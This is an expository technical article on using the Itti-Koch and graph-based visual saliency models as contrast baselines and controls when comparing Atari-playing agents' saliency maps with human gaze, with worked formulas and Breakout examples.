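# Itti-Koch and graph-based visual saliency as baselines for judging where game-playing agents look

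## What is compared: the agent's map, the player's gaze and a fixed saliency model

The Itti-Koch model and graph-based visual saliency (GBVS) are computer programs that vision scientists wrote to predict where people look. Each takes an image and returns a classical saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image stands out from its surroundings. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes the Itti-Koch model, which measures contrasts of colour, brightness and edge orientation. *Graph-Based Visual Saliency* (Harel, Koch and Perona, 2006) presents another way of turning measurements of this kind into a map.

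Researchers now also use the two programs to study neural-network agents that learn to play video games. Watching an agent play does not reveal which parts of the screen it depends on, but researchers can map those parts and compare the map with where human players look. Any resemblance may reflect only a shared response to contrast, because bright, isolated things can attract human eyes and also produce strong responses in an untrained network. A classical saliency map helps researchers check for this because it represents only contrast.

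### How an agent turns frames into actions

Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, running in an emulator. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, from a palette of 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for Atari agents with the deep Q-network (DQN). The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and crops it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four squares, because a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving.

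The stack passes through convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image) and then through a layer that combines their results. The network outputs one number for each of the game's 4 to 18 legal actions. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the future score after taking action a in situation s, with later points discounted. The agent takes the action with the largest number, except for a share of moves chosen at random. Training uses no labels for objects such as balls. After each move, it adjusts Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action; γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later points count. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the same four-frame input, feeding a somewhat larger network.

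Many later agents are actor-critics. Their network has one set of outputs, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and another output, the critic, that estimates the future score. They also usually take greyscale input, so the network receives no colour, which is one of the three features the Itti-Koch model measures.

From here on, the example is a single imagined frame of Breakout. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks, scores for each brick the ball knocks out, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. In the imagined frame, the ball is a few pixels wide and is coming down on the left over empty black, while the paddle is at the lower right. The wall runs across the upper part of the screen, with a gap at its left end that goes almost all the way through, and the score is above the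 wall.

### Two ways to map what matters to an agent

An agent saliency map scores how much each part of the frame matters to a trained agent. Some researchers build the agent so that they can read the map directly from it. *Learning to Predict Where to Look in Interactive Environments* (Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues, 2016) does this with a DQN. The network's last convolutional layer divides the frame into a 7 by 7 grid and represents each cell i as 64 numbers, C_i. An attention layer then uses C_i and the network's memory of earlier steps to compute a weight α_i for the cell. The 49 weights are positive and sum to 1. Only the weighted sum Σ α_i C_i reaches the part of the network that picks the action.

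The agent's map is the 49 weights laid back over the frame. The map is coarse because, with the filter sizes that Mousavi and colleagues give, each cell draws on a patch 36 pixels wide in a frame 84 pixels wide. A high weight on the cell around the ball may therefore partly reflect whatever else is nearby.

The other way works on any finished agent: alter a patch of the frame, run the network again and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the patch, since pasting in a grey square would add edges of its own. For each point (i, j) they mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself, most strongly at (i, j) and fading out around it, and compute

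S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and π stands for the actor's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Doing this at every fifth pixel of their 80 by 80 frames takes 256 runs of the network per map. Putting the critic's estimate in place of π gives a separate map of what matters to the forecast of the score. In the imagined frame the actor's map might mark the ball and the paddle. The critic's map might mark the gap in the wall, through which the ball could get behind the bricks and knock out many in a row. Greydanus and colleagues saw roughly this division of labour in a strong Breakout agent.

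An attention weight measures how much of a cell passes through the network, whether or not it changes the action, while a blur score measures how much the output changes under one chosen alteration of the frame. Other methods trace the output back to the pixels without altering the frame, either by following gradients or by layer-wise relevance propagation. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents with human players in six Atari games. They left out gradient maps because these can highlight regions that contain no relevant object.

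Nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so, as *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out, nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows it. The same paper describes how Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) altered the games, for instance by mirroring the Breakout wall, and found that popular explanations based on saliency maps often did not hold up. They concluded that the maps are useful for exploration but poor as explanations. The maps can still be checked indirectly. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five perturbation-based methods by testing whether each map depends on what the agent has learned, and by degrading the input to see whether the marked pixels mattered to the agent's decisions.

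### What eye tracking records, and what it misses

Only the fovea, the small central part of the retina, gives sharp vision, so people move their eyes about three times a second (*No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*). The pauses between movements, when the eye rests on one place, are called fixations. An eye tracker records where on the screen the gaze falls.

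The standard gaze recordings for Atari come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which tracked the eyes of four amateur players at 1,000 samples a second through 117 hours of play across 20 games. Each game froze on every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames a second if the player held one down. At normal speed, a player's reaction lags the screen by about a quarter of a second, and some dangers pass before the player can look at them. The pause gave players time to look. One simple frame of Frostbite took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several fixations and 1,158 milliseconds. Blurring each recorded position into a spot with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle turns the points into a gaze map.

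Agents make more mistakes than these players did and get into situations that no recorded player was ever in, so those frames have no human gaze to compare with. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on Atari-HEAD to predict the gaze map for a new frame. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a more recent model of how players sample the screen, uses the same technique. The "human" map in these studies is predicted rather than recorded.

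Even a perfect gaze recording captures only overt attention, which shows in where the eyes point. It misses covert attention, which goes to things the person is not looking at. Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, mapped covert attention by flashing probes at people who kept their eyes still and averaging the pupils' responses over many trials, but those conditions are very different from ordinary play. Guo and colleagues infer that human gaze on something is sufficient but not necessary for it to be important. "Not necessary" is hard to dispute, but "sufficient" seems a little too strong, since players also glance at things idly.

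In the imagined frame, the gaze map might show a single spot, on the ball or just ahead of it. It might show almost nothing on the paddle, which the player can follow from the corner of the eye, and nothing on the score. Guo and colleagues note that gaze rarely rests on the thing the player controls. An agent saliency map that marks both ball and paddle will therefore look less human than it may be. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame to make their maps, so the maps leave out whatever the agent remembers from earlier frames, much as a gaze map leaves out what the player remembers.

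Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover the missing part from play alone. They trained a network to mask most of the frame while leaving enough for a second network to predict the human player's next action. They treat whatever is left unmasked as relevant to the decision, whether or not the player looked at it. They note that there is no record of a player's inner attention to check the result against.

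### Bottom-up and top-down attention, and the sense of "non-learned"

Itti and Borji (2015), in *Computational models*, call attention bottom-up when the stimulus drives it and top-down when context or a goal does. A flashing light in an empty corner draws the eye bottom-up, while a player who checks the corner because enemies come out of it does so top-down. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, observe that both can operate at once, and in a video game they very often direct the eye to the same place. The Breakout ball is conspicuous because it is a light speck on black, but the player also has to track it to return it, so a fixation on the ball is not enough to tell which kind of attention caused it.

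Psychologists disagree about how to classify attentional habits formed by past reward. Some treat them as a third influence on attention, alongside conspicuousness and current goals. *Selection history* describes how people can favour things that are neither conspicuous nor useful for the task at hand. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *“Top-down” Does Not Mean “Voluntary”*, reply that top-down has always covered learning and expectation, and that a third category seems necessary only when top-down is confused with deliberate effort. Guo and colleagues use the broad sense when they describe the game's reward as a top-down signal that shapes an agent's map. The label matters little for a comparison with a contrast model, because such a model captures neither goals nor habits. But since habits can also guide gaze, gaze that departs from contrast need not be following a goal.

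Itti-Koch and GBVS are purely bottom-up, and they are non-learned in the narrow sense that nobody fits their parameters to gaze recordings or game data. Itti and colleagues set all of theirs by hand in advance, including the filters, the image scales to compare, four edge orientations and equal weights for colour, brightness and orientation. Different choices could have produced a different map. Kienzle, Wichmann and colleagues (2006), in *A Nonparametric Approach to Bottom-Up Visual Saliency*, object that models of this type need many such choices and that biology cannot always justify them.

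GBVS has a free parameter for how far apart two places can be and still influence each other, which Harel and colleagues set to between a tenth and a fifth of the map's width. They also scored several versions against the fixations of people viewing photographs of nature, not game frames, so gaze data played some part in showing which version was best. That part was small, because the graph-based versions they list all scored between about 97 and 98 per cent of what one group of viewers achieves in predicting another.

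In the imagined frame, a classical saliency map would probably mark the edges of the brick wall and the digits of the score. It is less certain to mark the ball, because the Itti-Koch model measures contrast at no finer than a quarter of the image's resolution, where an object a few pixels wide nearly disappears unless the frame is enlarged first.

### A rival for the learned map, or a control on it

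Researchers use classical saliency maps in two ways. The first is as a baseline for predicting human gaze. They score the classical map and a learned map against the same human data to see whether the learned map does better than contrast alone. Mousavi and colleagues used both Itti-Koch and GBVS this way, but in place of eye tracking they had mouse clicks from people who marked where a player should look. How much a better score means depends on what the learned map was trained on. A gaze network has trained on human gaze from the same games, so it should beat a formula that has not. An agent has trained only on the game's score, so if its map predicts gaze better than contrast does, the improvement came from learning to play.

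When the classical saliency map serves as a control, it is compared with the agent's map to see how similar the two are. This comparison needs no human data, though Guo and colleagues also report similarity to gaze. They add a map of optical flow (an estimate of how far each part of the image moved between two frames) as a further control. They call Itti-Koch a "control" model in one place and a "baseline" in another, and the shared word makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

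The answers can differ widely. Suppose that in some frame the Itti-Koch map has a Pearson correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) of 0.2 with gaze and 0.9 with the agent's map. The agent's map could then correlate with gaze anywhere between −0.25 and 0.61. At the top of that range, the agent would score three times as high as Itti-Koch against human gaze, so it would beat the rival, but it would fail the control because its map is nearly the same as the Itti-Koch map. Conversely, an agent that depends mainly on the gap in the Breakout wall may match neither gaze nor contrast, and so lose to the rival even though its map doesn't copy the image's edges.

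The way researchers make blur maps is another reason to use a fixed saliency model as a control. Blurring a patch of flat black doesn't change it, so the patch scores zero whatever the agent has learned. Every place a blur map marks therefore has some contrast in it or close by, and even an excellent agent's map will somewhat resemble a classical saliency map.

A strong likeness between the agent's map and the saliency model's does not prove that the agent ignores the task, because conspicuous things can matter to the task. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the agent's map falls on each object in Breakout. By the end of training, about 60 per cent fell on the bricks in DQN and a closely related agent, compared with about 20 per cent in two actor-critic agents. A contrast detector would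 also mark a large, bright wall of bricks, so the maps alone can't rule out that the 60 per cent is an artefact. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the two DQN-type agents lost nearly all of their score at some points during training, while the actor-critics played as before.

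## Computing an Itti-Koch map

The Itti-Koch model is a computer implementation of feature-integration theory, which the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980 to explain human vision. According to the theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and edge orientation everywhere in view at once, but it has to direct attention to a place before it can combine the features there into an object. This would explain why people spot a red bar among green bars at a glance, however many green bars there are, but take longer to find a single red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones as more bars are added.

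Most of the model's architecture comes from Koch and Ullman's *Selecting One Among the Many* (1984), published in a journal the next year as *Shifts in selective visual attention*. It proposed a way for a network of simple neurons to choose which place to attend to. Each feature has its own map of the visual field, in which places that differ from their neighbours respond most strongly. All the feature maps feed a single saliency map, which records how much each place stands out but not why. A "winner-take-all" network finds the highest point, and the response there then fades so that attention can move on. Itti, Koch and Niebur's 1998 paper added the specific filters and a rule for combining the maps, so that a computer could run the scheme on any colour image.

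### From an image to 42 feature maps

Itti and colleagues usually start with an image of 640 by 480 pixels. They blur it slightly, keep every second pixel in each direction, and repeat. This produces a Gaussian pyramid of nine copies, from scale 0, the original, to scale 8, which is 1/256 as wide. The final map has the resolution of scale 4, which for this image is 40 by 30 values, each covering a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Atari frames are much smaller, so their maps have even fewer values.

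The first channel is intensity, the mean of the red, green and blue values at each pixel:

I = (r + g + b)/3

For the colour channel, the program divides r, g and b by I, so that a dim red and a bright red count as the same hue. It does this only where I is more than a tenth of its maximum in the image. Elsewhere it sets all three to zero, because people can't see differences of hue in very dark areas. It then computes four colour values and replaces any negative result with zero:

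R = r − (g + b)/2

G = g − (r + b)/2

B = b − (r + g)/2

Y = (r + g)/2 − |r − g|/2 − b

A pure red pixel gets a positive R and zero for G, B and Y. White and grey pixels have equal r, g and b, so they get zero for all four, and a white ball on a black screen can stand out only through the intensity and orientation channels. White score digits set the maximum intensity for the whole frame, so the cut-off at a tenth of that maximum makes the program treat a darker blue enemy below it as colourless.

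The orientation channel comes from Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade out towards their borders. Each filter responds most to edges and bars that line up with its stripes. The program applies the filters to the intensity image at four angles θ (0°, 45°, 90° and 135°), which gives a value O(σ, θ) for each angle at every scale σ.

None of these values yet measures how much a place stands out. For that the program imitates cells in the retina and early visual cortex, which respond when a small central area differs from the area around it. A pixel at a fine scale c serves as the centre, and the corresponding pixel at a coarser scale s, which averages over a wider area, serves as the surround. The symbol ⊖ below means enlarging the coarser map to the size of the finer one and subtracting pixel by pixel:

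I(c, s) = |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|

RG(c, s) = |(R(c) − G(c)) ⊖ (G(s) − R(s))|

BY(c, s) = |(B(c) − Y(c)) ⊖ (Y(s) − B(s))|

O(c, s, θ) = |O(c, θ) ⊖ O(s, θ)|

The centre scale is 2, 3 or 4, and the surround is three or four scales coarser. This makes six pairs: 2–5, 2–6, 3–6, 3–7, 4–7 and 4–8. For each pair, intensity gives one map, colour gives two and orientation gives four, so there are 6 + 12 + 24 = 42 feature maps.

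Coding the colour formulas exactly as printed in the 1998 paper gives the wrong result. For a pure red spot on pure green, R − G is 3 in the centre and −3 in the surround. The printed RG formula uses G(s) − R(s) for the surround, so it gives |3 − 3| = 0 and misses the contrast it should detect, while a screen that is red all over gets |3 − (−3)| = 6. *Realistic Avatar Eye and Head Animation Using a Neurobiological Model* (Itti, Dhavale and Pighin, 2003) uses R(s) − G(s) instead, which gives 6 for the spot and 0 for the uniform screen.

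### The normalisation operator

Simply adding up 42 maps would work badly. An object that stands out sharply in two of them could disappear under the noise in the other forty, and values from a colour filter and an edge filter aren't in comparable units. The model has no task to tell it which maps to favour, so Itti and colleagues weight each map by how close it comes to having a single outstanding peak. Their operator, N, has three steps:

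1. Rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to a fixed maximum M.
2. Find the highest peak, which now has the value M, and compute m̄, the average height of all the other local peaks.
3. Multiply the whole map by (M − m̄)².

If M is 1 and a map has one strong peak while the others average 0.1, the operator multiplies the map by (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If the others average 0.9, the multiplier is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Both maps had the same highest value before the third step, but afterward the first map's highest value is 81 times the second's. Without the square, the ratio would be 9. A map whose peaks are all equal becomes zero everywhere. Flat areas have no peaks, so they don't affect the multiplier.

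The program applies N to every feature map, shrinks the results to scale 4 and adds them up by channel. Itti and colleagues call the three sums conspicuity maps. With ⊕ for shrinking and adding over the six scale pairs, they are:

Ī = ⊕ N(I(c, s))

C̄ = ⊕ [N(RG(c, s)) + N(BY(c, s))]

Ō = Σ_θ N(⊕ N(O(c, s, θ)))

The saliency map is the average of the three after another round of normalisation:

S = ⅓ [N(Ī) + N(C̄) + N(Ō)]

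Itti and colleagues normalise the channels separately because they assume similar features compete strongly with each other, while different kinds of feature contribute independently.

N begins by stretching a map to the full range, so the last round partly undoes the earlier ones. If all six intensity maps were multiplied by 0.01, N would still stretch their sum back up to M before weighting it again. The earlier rounds therefore determine which scales and which colour pair dominate within a channel, and the last round determines how much each channel counts in S. In any given frame, one channel can easily count many times more than another, even though each is multiplied by the same factor of ⅓.

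A shooting game might show eight identical white enemies in a row on a black background, with one red bonus capsule below them. The enemies are white, so they don't appear in the colour channel. The capsule is the only strong peak there, and if the faint remaining peaks average 0.1, it keeps 0.81 of its height. In the intensity channel, the enemies form eight nearly equal peaks. If the peaks below the highest average 0.9, the highest keeps only 0.01 of its height. After the division by three, the capsule gets 0.27 from colour and the highest enemy gets about 0.003 from intensity. Orientation adds little for the enemies, since eight identical shapes again produce eight similar peaks.

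The finished map has a bright spot on the capsule and almost nothing on the row. But the player may have to watch the one enemy directly overhead that is about to fire. That enemy looks just like its neighbours and matters only because of where the player's ship is. If the game turned an enemy red before it fired, the map would mark it, so the model can detect a danger that the game's designers have made visually distinct.

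N only suppresses maps relative to one another. It multiplies every point in a map by the same number, so it can't change their order. Suppose a white flying saucer appears with an intensity peak of 1 while the enemies' peaks are at 0.8. N multiplies the whole map by 0.04, so the saucer is still only 1.25 times as strong as each enemy. The row of enemies can also avoid suppression if they are too close together for the coarser scales to separate. They then blur into one band, which counts as a single unusual object, and the map marks the band without favouring any enemy in it.

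Itti and Koch (2001), in *Feature combination strategies for saliency-based visual attention systems*, tested the operator on three sets of colour photographs by counting how many wrong places the model picked before it reached the most salient target. Plain addition did worst. The operator did up to four times better, as did a method that needs more computation, in which places within a map compete with each other. Weights learned for a particular kind of target did best, three to eight times better than plain addition, but they generalised poorly. These results support the operator as a general-purpose way of finding conspicuous objects, but they don't show how well it predicts where people look, because the experimenters chose the targets.

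Ouerhani, Bur and Hügli, in *Linear vs. Nonlinear Feature Combination for Saliency Computation* (2006), tracked the eye movements of people looking at 40 images for five seconds each, with 20 viewers for most of the images. Replacing the (M − m̄)² weight with a simpler one, the map's maximum divided by its mean, made little difference. Squaring every value within each map before adding the maps more than doubled the score, because it removed faint background that otherwise builds up with each addition. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, which measured how far the average saliency at the fixated points exceeded the map's overall average, as a fraction of that average. Emptying the background lowers the overall average, which raises the score as long as people look at the peaks. Still, a researcher can change how well an Itti-Koch baseline does by combining the same feature maps differently.

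Itti, Dhavale and Pighin used the more expensive kind of competition. They put each feature map X, scaled from 0 to 1, through ten rounds of

X ← max(0, X + X ∗ DoG − 0.02)

where ∗ means filtering and DoG is a difference of Gaussians, a filter that strengthens a point through its close neighbours and weakens it through those further away. Here the outcome for each enemy depends on what is near it. One that has strayed from the row can outlast the others even if it is no brighter, which the 1998 operator doesn't allow.

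### From the map to a sequence of places

The 1998 model also uses S to predict the order in which attention visits different places. Each point of the map charges a simulated neuron, and the neuron at the most salient point charges fastest. The first neuron in the winner-take-all layer to reach its threshold fires, which moves the focus of attention to that place, resets the layer, and inhibits that area of the saliency map so that the next most salient place can win. This inhibition is called "inhibition of return".

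The focus of attention is a disc whose radius is one-sixth of the image's shorter side, or 80 pixels in a 640 by 480 image. To match psychological experiments, Itti and colleagues make attention jump every 30 to 70 milliseconds of simulated time and keep each visited area inhibited for 500 to 900 milliseconds. They also add a slight preference for places near the current one, as Koch and Ullman had suggested. The 1998 model doesn't include Koch and Ullman's other suggestion, a preference for places with similar features.

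Koch and Ullman spent much of their paper on how neurons could find a maximum. If every unit inhibits every other, the network tends to oscillate without settling. They proposed a knockout tournament in which small groups of neighbours compete and the winners go on to the next level. A second set of units traces the final winner back to its location. With a million inputs compared ten at a time, this takes at most 12 steps, which they judged broadly compatible with estimates that people need 30 to 50 milliseconds to shift attention.

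At these speeds the sequence describes covert attention, since the eyes move far less often. To turn it into eye movements, Itti, Dhavale and Pighin had to add a rule that the simulated eye jumps only when the last four shifts of attention have landed within about 10 degrees of each other and at least 7.5 degrees from where the eye is pointing. A researcher comparing the model's map with a gaze map or an agent saliency map can stop at S.

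### Flicker and motion

The 1998 model takes one still image at a time, and Itti and colleagues list the lack of a motion channel among its limitations. Itti, Dhavale and Pighin added two channels so that the model could drive the eyes of an animated face watching video. The flicker channel measures how much each pixel's intensity changed since the previous frame:

F_n = |I_n − I_(n−1)|

The motion channel also takes direction into account. For each of the four Gabor angles, the program makes a copy P of the orientation map O, shifted by one pixel at right angles to the stripes, and computes

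V_n = |O_n · P_(n−1) − O_(n−1) · P_n|

If an edge hasn't moved, the two products are equal and cancel. If it has moved one pixel in the direction of the shift, the first product is large where the edge now is and the second is not. The program does this at every scale of the pyramid. A shift of one pixel at scale 8 equals 256 pixels in the original, so the program can also detect fast movement. The flicker and motion channels then go through the same centre-surround step, which adds 6 flicker maps and 24 motion maps, for a total of 72.

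These channels could change the result a great deal in a game. In the imagined Breakout frame, the ball is moving while the wall and the score are still. If the ball is large enough to register at scale 2, it will be one of very few peaks in the flicker maps, so the normalisation will give those maps more weight. In a game with a scrolling background, much of the screen changes at once, so the flicker maps gain less weight.

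Itti, Dhavale and Pighin ran the extended model on videos that included clips from game consoles. They report that it locked well onto the main character and its enemies, but this was their own impression, as they had no gaze recordings to compare it with. In some clips, the model stayed fixed on brightly coloured health indicators. It couldn't shift away from them because inhibition of return had been turned off to let it follow moving objects. The researchers had tried to favour changing areas by multiplying the saliency map by a map of recent change, but this didn't help when the indicators were also animated.

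### What the model predicts

Itti and colleagues present the model as a complete account of bottom-up saliency. The clearest evidence comes from visual search, where the model reproduces two patterns seen in people. When a target differed from everything around it in colour, intensity, orientation or size alone, the model always attended to it first, however many other items there were. When only a combination of features set the target apart, search time rose in proportion to the number of items. *A saliency-based search mechanism for overt and covert shifts of visual attention* (2000) also tests the model on a much harder search task, again guided by the stimulus alone.

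The 1998 evidence about free viewing, in which people look at a picture with no particular goal, is less direct because Itti and colleagues didn't record eye movements. Earlier work had found that people looking at grey photographs tend to fixate areas rich in fine detail, so Itti and colleagues checked whether the model also selected such areas. In 258 photographs, the first place the model selected had 2.5 times the average amount of detail, and the eighth had 1.6 times. They acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily mean the model's path resembles human fixations. Itti, Dhavale and Pighin later cited two studies that had found good agreement between the model and the eye movements of people looking at still images.

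The same comparison showed that detailed areas can have low saliency. Speckled areas do, because every part of them looks much like the rest. Researchers who use the model as a control for image contrast are therefore controlling only for contrast that is unusual within the frame. An agent that responded equally to every sharp edge could differ from the Itti-Koch map even if it had learned nothing about the game.

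The model can't detect a target that stands out only by a feature it doesn't measure, such as a T-junction or the end of a line, and it doesn't recognise objects. Its creators did not offer it as an account of where people look during a task. Itti and colleagues note that eye movements can depart from the path of attention when people control them deliberately. Koch and Ullman had suggested that higher brain areas might change how much each feature counts, but the 1998 model has no such input. In their review of attention models, Itti and Koch say that understanding a scene and recognising its objects strongly constrain where attention goes. Itti, Dhavale and Pighin call their treatment of tasks "embryonic" and say a fuller one would first need a program that can recognise objects in any scene.

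## Computing a graph-based visual saliency map

Harel and colleagues use much the same measurements as the Itti-Koch model but process them differently. They split every saliency model into three steps. Extraction measures features such as brightness and edge orientation across the image. Activation finds the places in each feature map that are unusual for their surroundings. Normalisation sharpens the results so that their sum isn't nearly uniform. The Itti-Koch model activates by subtracting a coarse copy of a map from a fine one and normalises with the operator N, whereas GBVS uses random walks for both steps.

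GBVS scores each cell of a feature map by the share of time a random walk spends there. At each step, the walk is more likely to move to a cell that is close by and looks different from the current one. Over a very long walk, these shares settle to fixed values, called the walk's equilibrium distribution. Cells that differ from their surroundings get large shares.

### The activation walk

The program first shrinks each feature map to a small grid, which in Harel and colleagues' experiments had 25 by 37 cells. It then links every cell to every other. If M(i) is the feature's value in cell i, the link between cells i and j has the weight

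w(i, j) = |log(M(i)/M(j))| · F(i, j)

F(i, j) = exp(−D²/2σ²)

where D is the distance between the two cells and σ sets how far apart cells can be and still affect each other. The logarithm measures dissimilarity. It is zero for equal values and depends only on their ratio, so 1 against 4 counts the same as 10 against 40. F is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls to about 0.01 at a distance of 3σ.

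The grid is small because the method links every pair of cells. A grid of 925 cells has about 427,000 pairs, whereas a full-size 84 by 84 game frame would have about 25 million.

From cell i, the walker moves to cell j with probability w(i, j)/W(i), where W(i) is the total weight of all the links at i. Harel and colleagues find the equilibrium by starting the walker anywhere with equal probability and applying these moves again and again until the distribution stops changing. There is a shortcut, because each link has the same weight in both directions. Let T be the sum of W over all cells, and suppose the walker is in cell i with probability W(i)/T. The probability of being in i and then moving to j is

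(W(i)/T) · (w(i, j)/W(i)) = w(i, j)/T

The probability of being in j and moving to i is also w(i, j)/T. Traffic between every pair of cells balances, so the distribution doesn't change, which makes it the equilibrium. The activation of a cell is therefore its share of the total link weight:

A(i) = W(i)/T

A cell's activation is the sum of its contrasts with all other cells, weighted so that nearby cells count most. A program can calculate this sum directly, without simulating a random walk.

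For example, in a row of five cells with the values 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, the links between the four outer cells have no weight because their values are equal. The middle cell differs from each of them by log 4, or about 1.39. If σ is 1, its links to the adjacent cells weigh 1.39 × 0.61 = 0.84, and its links to the end cells weigh 1.39 × 0.135 = 0.19. The total weights along the row are 0.19, 0.84, 2.06, 0.84 and 0.19. Dividing by their sum gives activations of about 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The middle cell gets half because every link with nonzero weight has one end there. The cells beside it get about four times as much as the end cells although all four hold the same value, so GBVS surrounds a small bright object with a halo of activation.

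Repeated multiplication, the published method, never settles on this example. Every move leads into or out of the middle cell, so the probability of finding the walker there alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. The walk converges only if it doesn't cycle between fixed groups of cells. Harel and colleagues argue for convergence only from the fact that every cell can be reached from every other, which guarantees a single equilibrium but not that the walk settles into it. Three different values anywhere in the map are enough to prevent the cycling, and a photograph always has them. A very plain game frame might not, and then the direct formula is safer.

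The logarithm can also fail on game frames, because large areas of flat black produce zeros in some feature maps, and the ratio of a number to zero has no finite logarithm. Harel and colleagues found that the plain difference |M(i) − M(j)| also worked well. It is defined when values are zero, and it gives the same activations in the five-cell example. If a whole feature map is flat, all the links have zero weight under either formula, and the program needs a separate rule for what to return.

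### The normalisation walk

A second walk takes the activation map and concentrates it. The weight of a move from i to j is now

v(i, j) = A(j) · F(i, j)

so the walker favours nearby cells with high activation. A cell also has a link to itself, which lets the walker stay put and rules out the oscillation. These weights differ in the two directions, but multiplying v(i, j) by A(i) makes them symmetric, and the same balancing argument then gives an equilibrium proportional to

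A(i) · Σ_j A(j) F(i, j)

Each cell's activation is multiplied by the sum of the activations in its neighbourhood, including its own. In the example, these sums are about 0.24, 0.56, 0.76, 0.56 and 0.24. Multiplying and rescaling gives activations of 0.02, 0.18, 0.60, 0.18 and 0.02. Harel and colleagues run this step two to four times, each time on the previous result. Four runs would bring the middle cell to about 0.84.

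The program then adds the finished maps together. Every map from the normalisation walk sums to 1, so the walk, unlike N, doesn't give some feature maps more weight than others. This changes the result for the row of eight white enemies with one red capsule below them. The Itti-Koch model gave the highest-scoring enemy about a ninetieth of the capsule's score. In GBVS with a colour channel, the enemies would share the intensity map's total roughly equally, while the capsule would take most of a colour map's total. Each enemy would then score roughly an eighth as much as the capsule, which is faint but still visible.

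### Where the centre bias comes from

The activation formula adds up a cell's contrasts with nearby cells, and a cell in the middle of the grid has more nearby cells than one at the border. A corner cell has neighbours in only one quarter of the directions. On a 25 by 37 grid with σ = 5, a corner cell would get only about 0.29 of the central cell's activation if the average contrast between cells were the same everywhere.

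The normalisation walk adds to the centre bias. Given five equal activations in a row and σ = 1, it returns about 0.16, 0.22, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.16. Harel and colleagues describe this bias as emergent rather than designed. In the imagined Breakout frame, it would lower the saliency of the score at the top and the paddle at the lower right, whatever their contrast.

### The test on photographs of nature

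Harel and colleagues tested GBVS on eye movements that Einhäuser and colleagues had recorded from seven people looking at greyscale photographs of nature. The set had 108 photographs, each in nine modifications, most of which raised or lowered the contrast in circular patches. Harel and colleagues used the 749 versions for which they had gaze data from three viewers, with 24,149 fixations in all. The pictures filled 76 by 55 degrees of the visual field, far more than a game on a desktop monitor does.

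Every algorithm in the comparison received the same twelve feature maps: four edge orientations, local contrast and brightness, each at two scales. Any difference in score therefore came from activation and normalisation. The shared maps also meant that the Itti-Koch algorithms ran without colour and with fewer scale pairs than the 1998 paper specifies.

Harel and colleagues scored each map by AUC, which measures how well its values separate the places people looked at from the rest. For a human-based control, they blurred two viewers' fixations into a map, scored it against the third viewer's, and averaged over the three ways of doing this. The best version of GBVS reached 98 per cent of the control's AUC, and three versions of the Itti-Koch approach reached 83 or 84 per cent.

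These percentages make the Itti-Koch algorithms look better than they were, because a map of random numbers has an AUC of 0.5, not zero. The algorithms' median AUC was 0.55, which implies about 0.65 for the human control and 0.64 for GBVS. A random map would therefore have scored about 76 per cent on the same scale. The Itti-Koch algorithms closed about a third of the gap between chance and the control, and GBVS closed about nine-tenths. The control's own score was modest because it used only two people's fixations to predict a third person's, and Harel and colleagues note that a true upper bound would need many more viewers.

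Nearly all the gain came from the activation walk, which reached 97.5 per cent without normalisation. Applying the 1998 operator N left that figure unchanged, while the normalisation walk raised it to 98.1 per cent.

Part of GBVS's gain over Itti-Koch came from centre bias. Harel and colleagues measured this bias by running GBVS on a uniform image, then multiplied the Itti-Koch maps by the result. This closed 20 per cent of the gap to GBVS for the version of Itti-Koch that uses repeated local competition, and 90 per cent for the version that uses N. Centre bias therefore explains all but about 1.4 of the 14 percentage points by which GBVS beat the 1998 method.

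"Graph-Based Visual Saliency" suggests that a central preference predicts gaze because photographers put their subjects in the middle and because people tend to turn their heads until they are looking straight ahead. The first reason can't apply here because the photographs had no central subject. To explain the rest of GBVS's advantage over Itti-Koch, the paper proposes that GBVS handles salient regions of different sizes better. Itti-Koch subtracts a coarse scale from a fine one, which tends to mark the borders of a large region and miss its interior. In GBVS, a cell deep inside the region still has links to cells outside it.

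### Both models on photographs today

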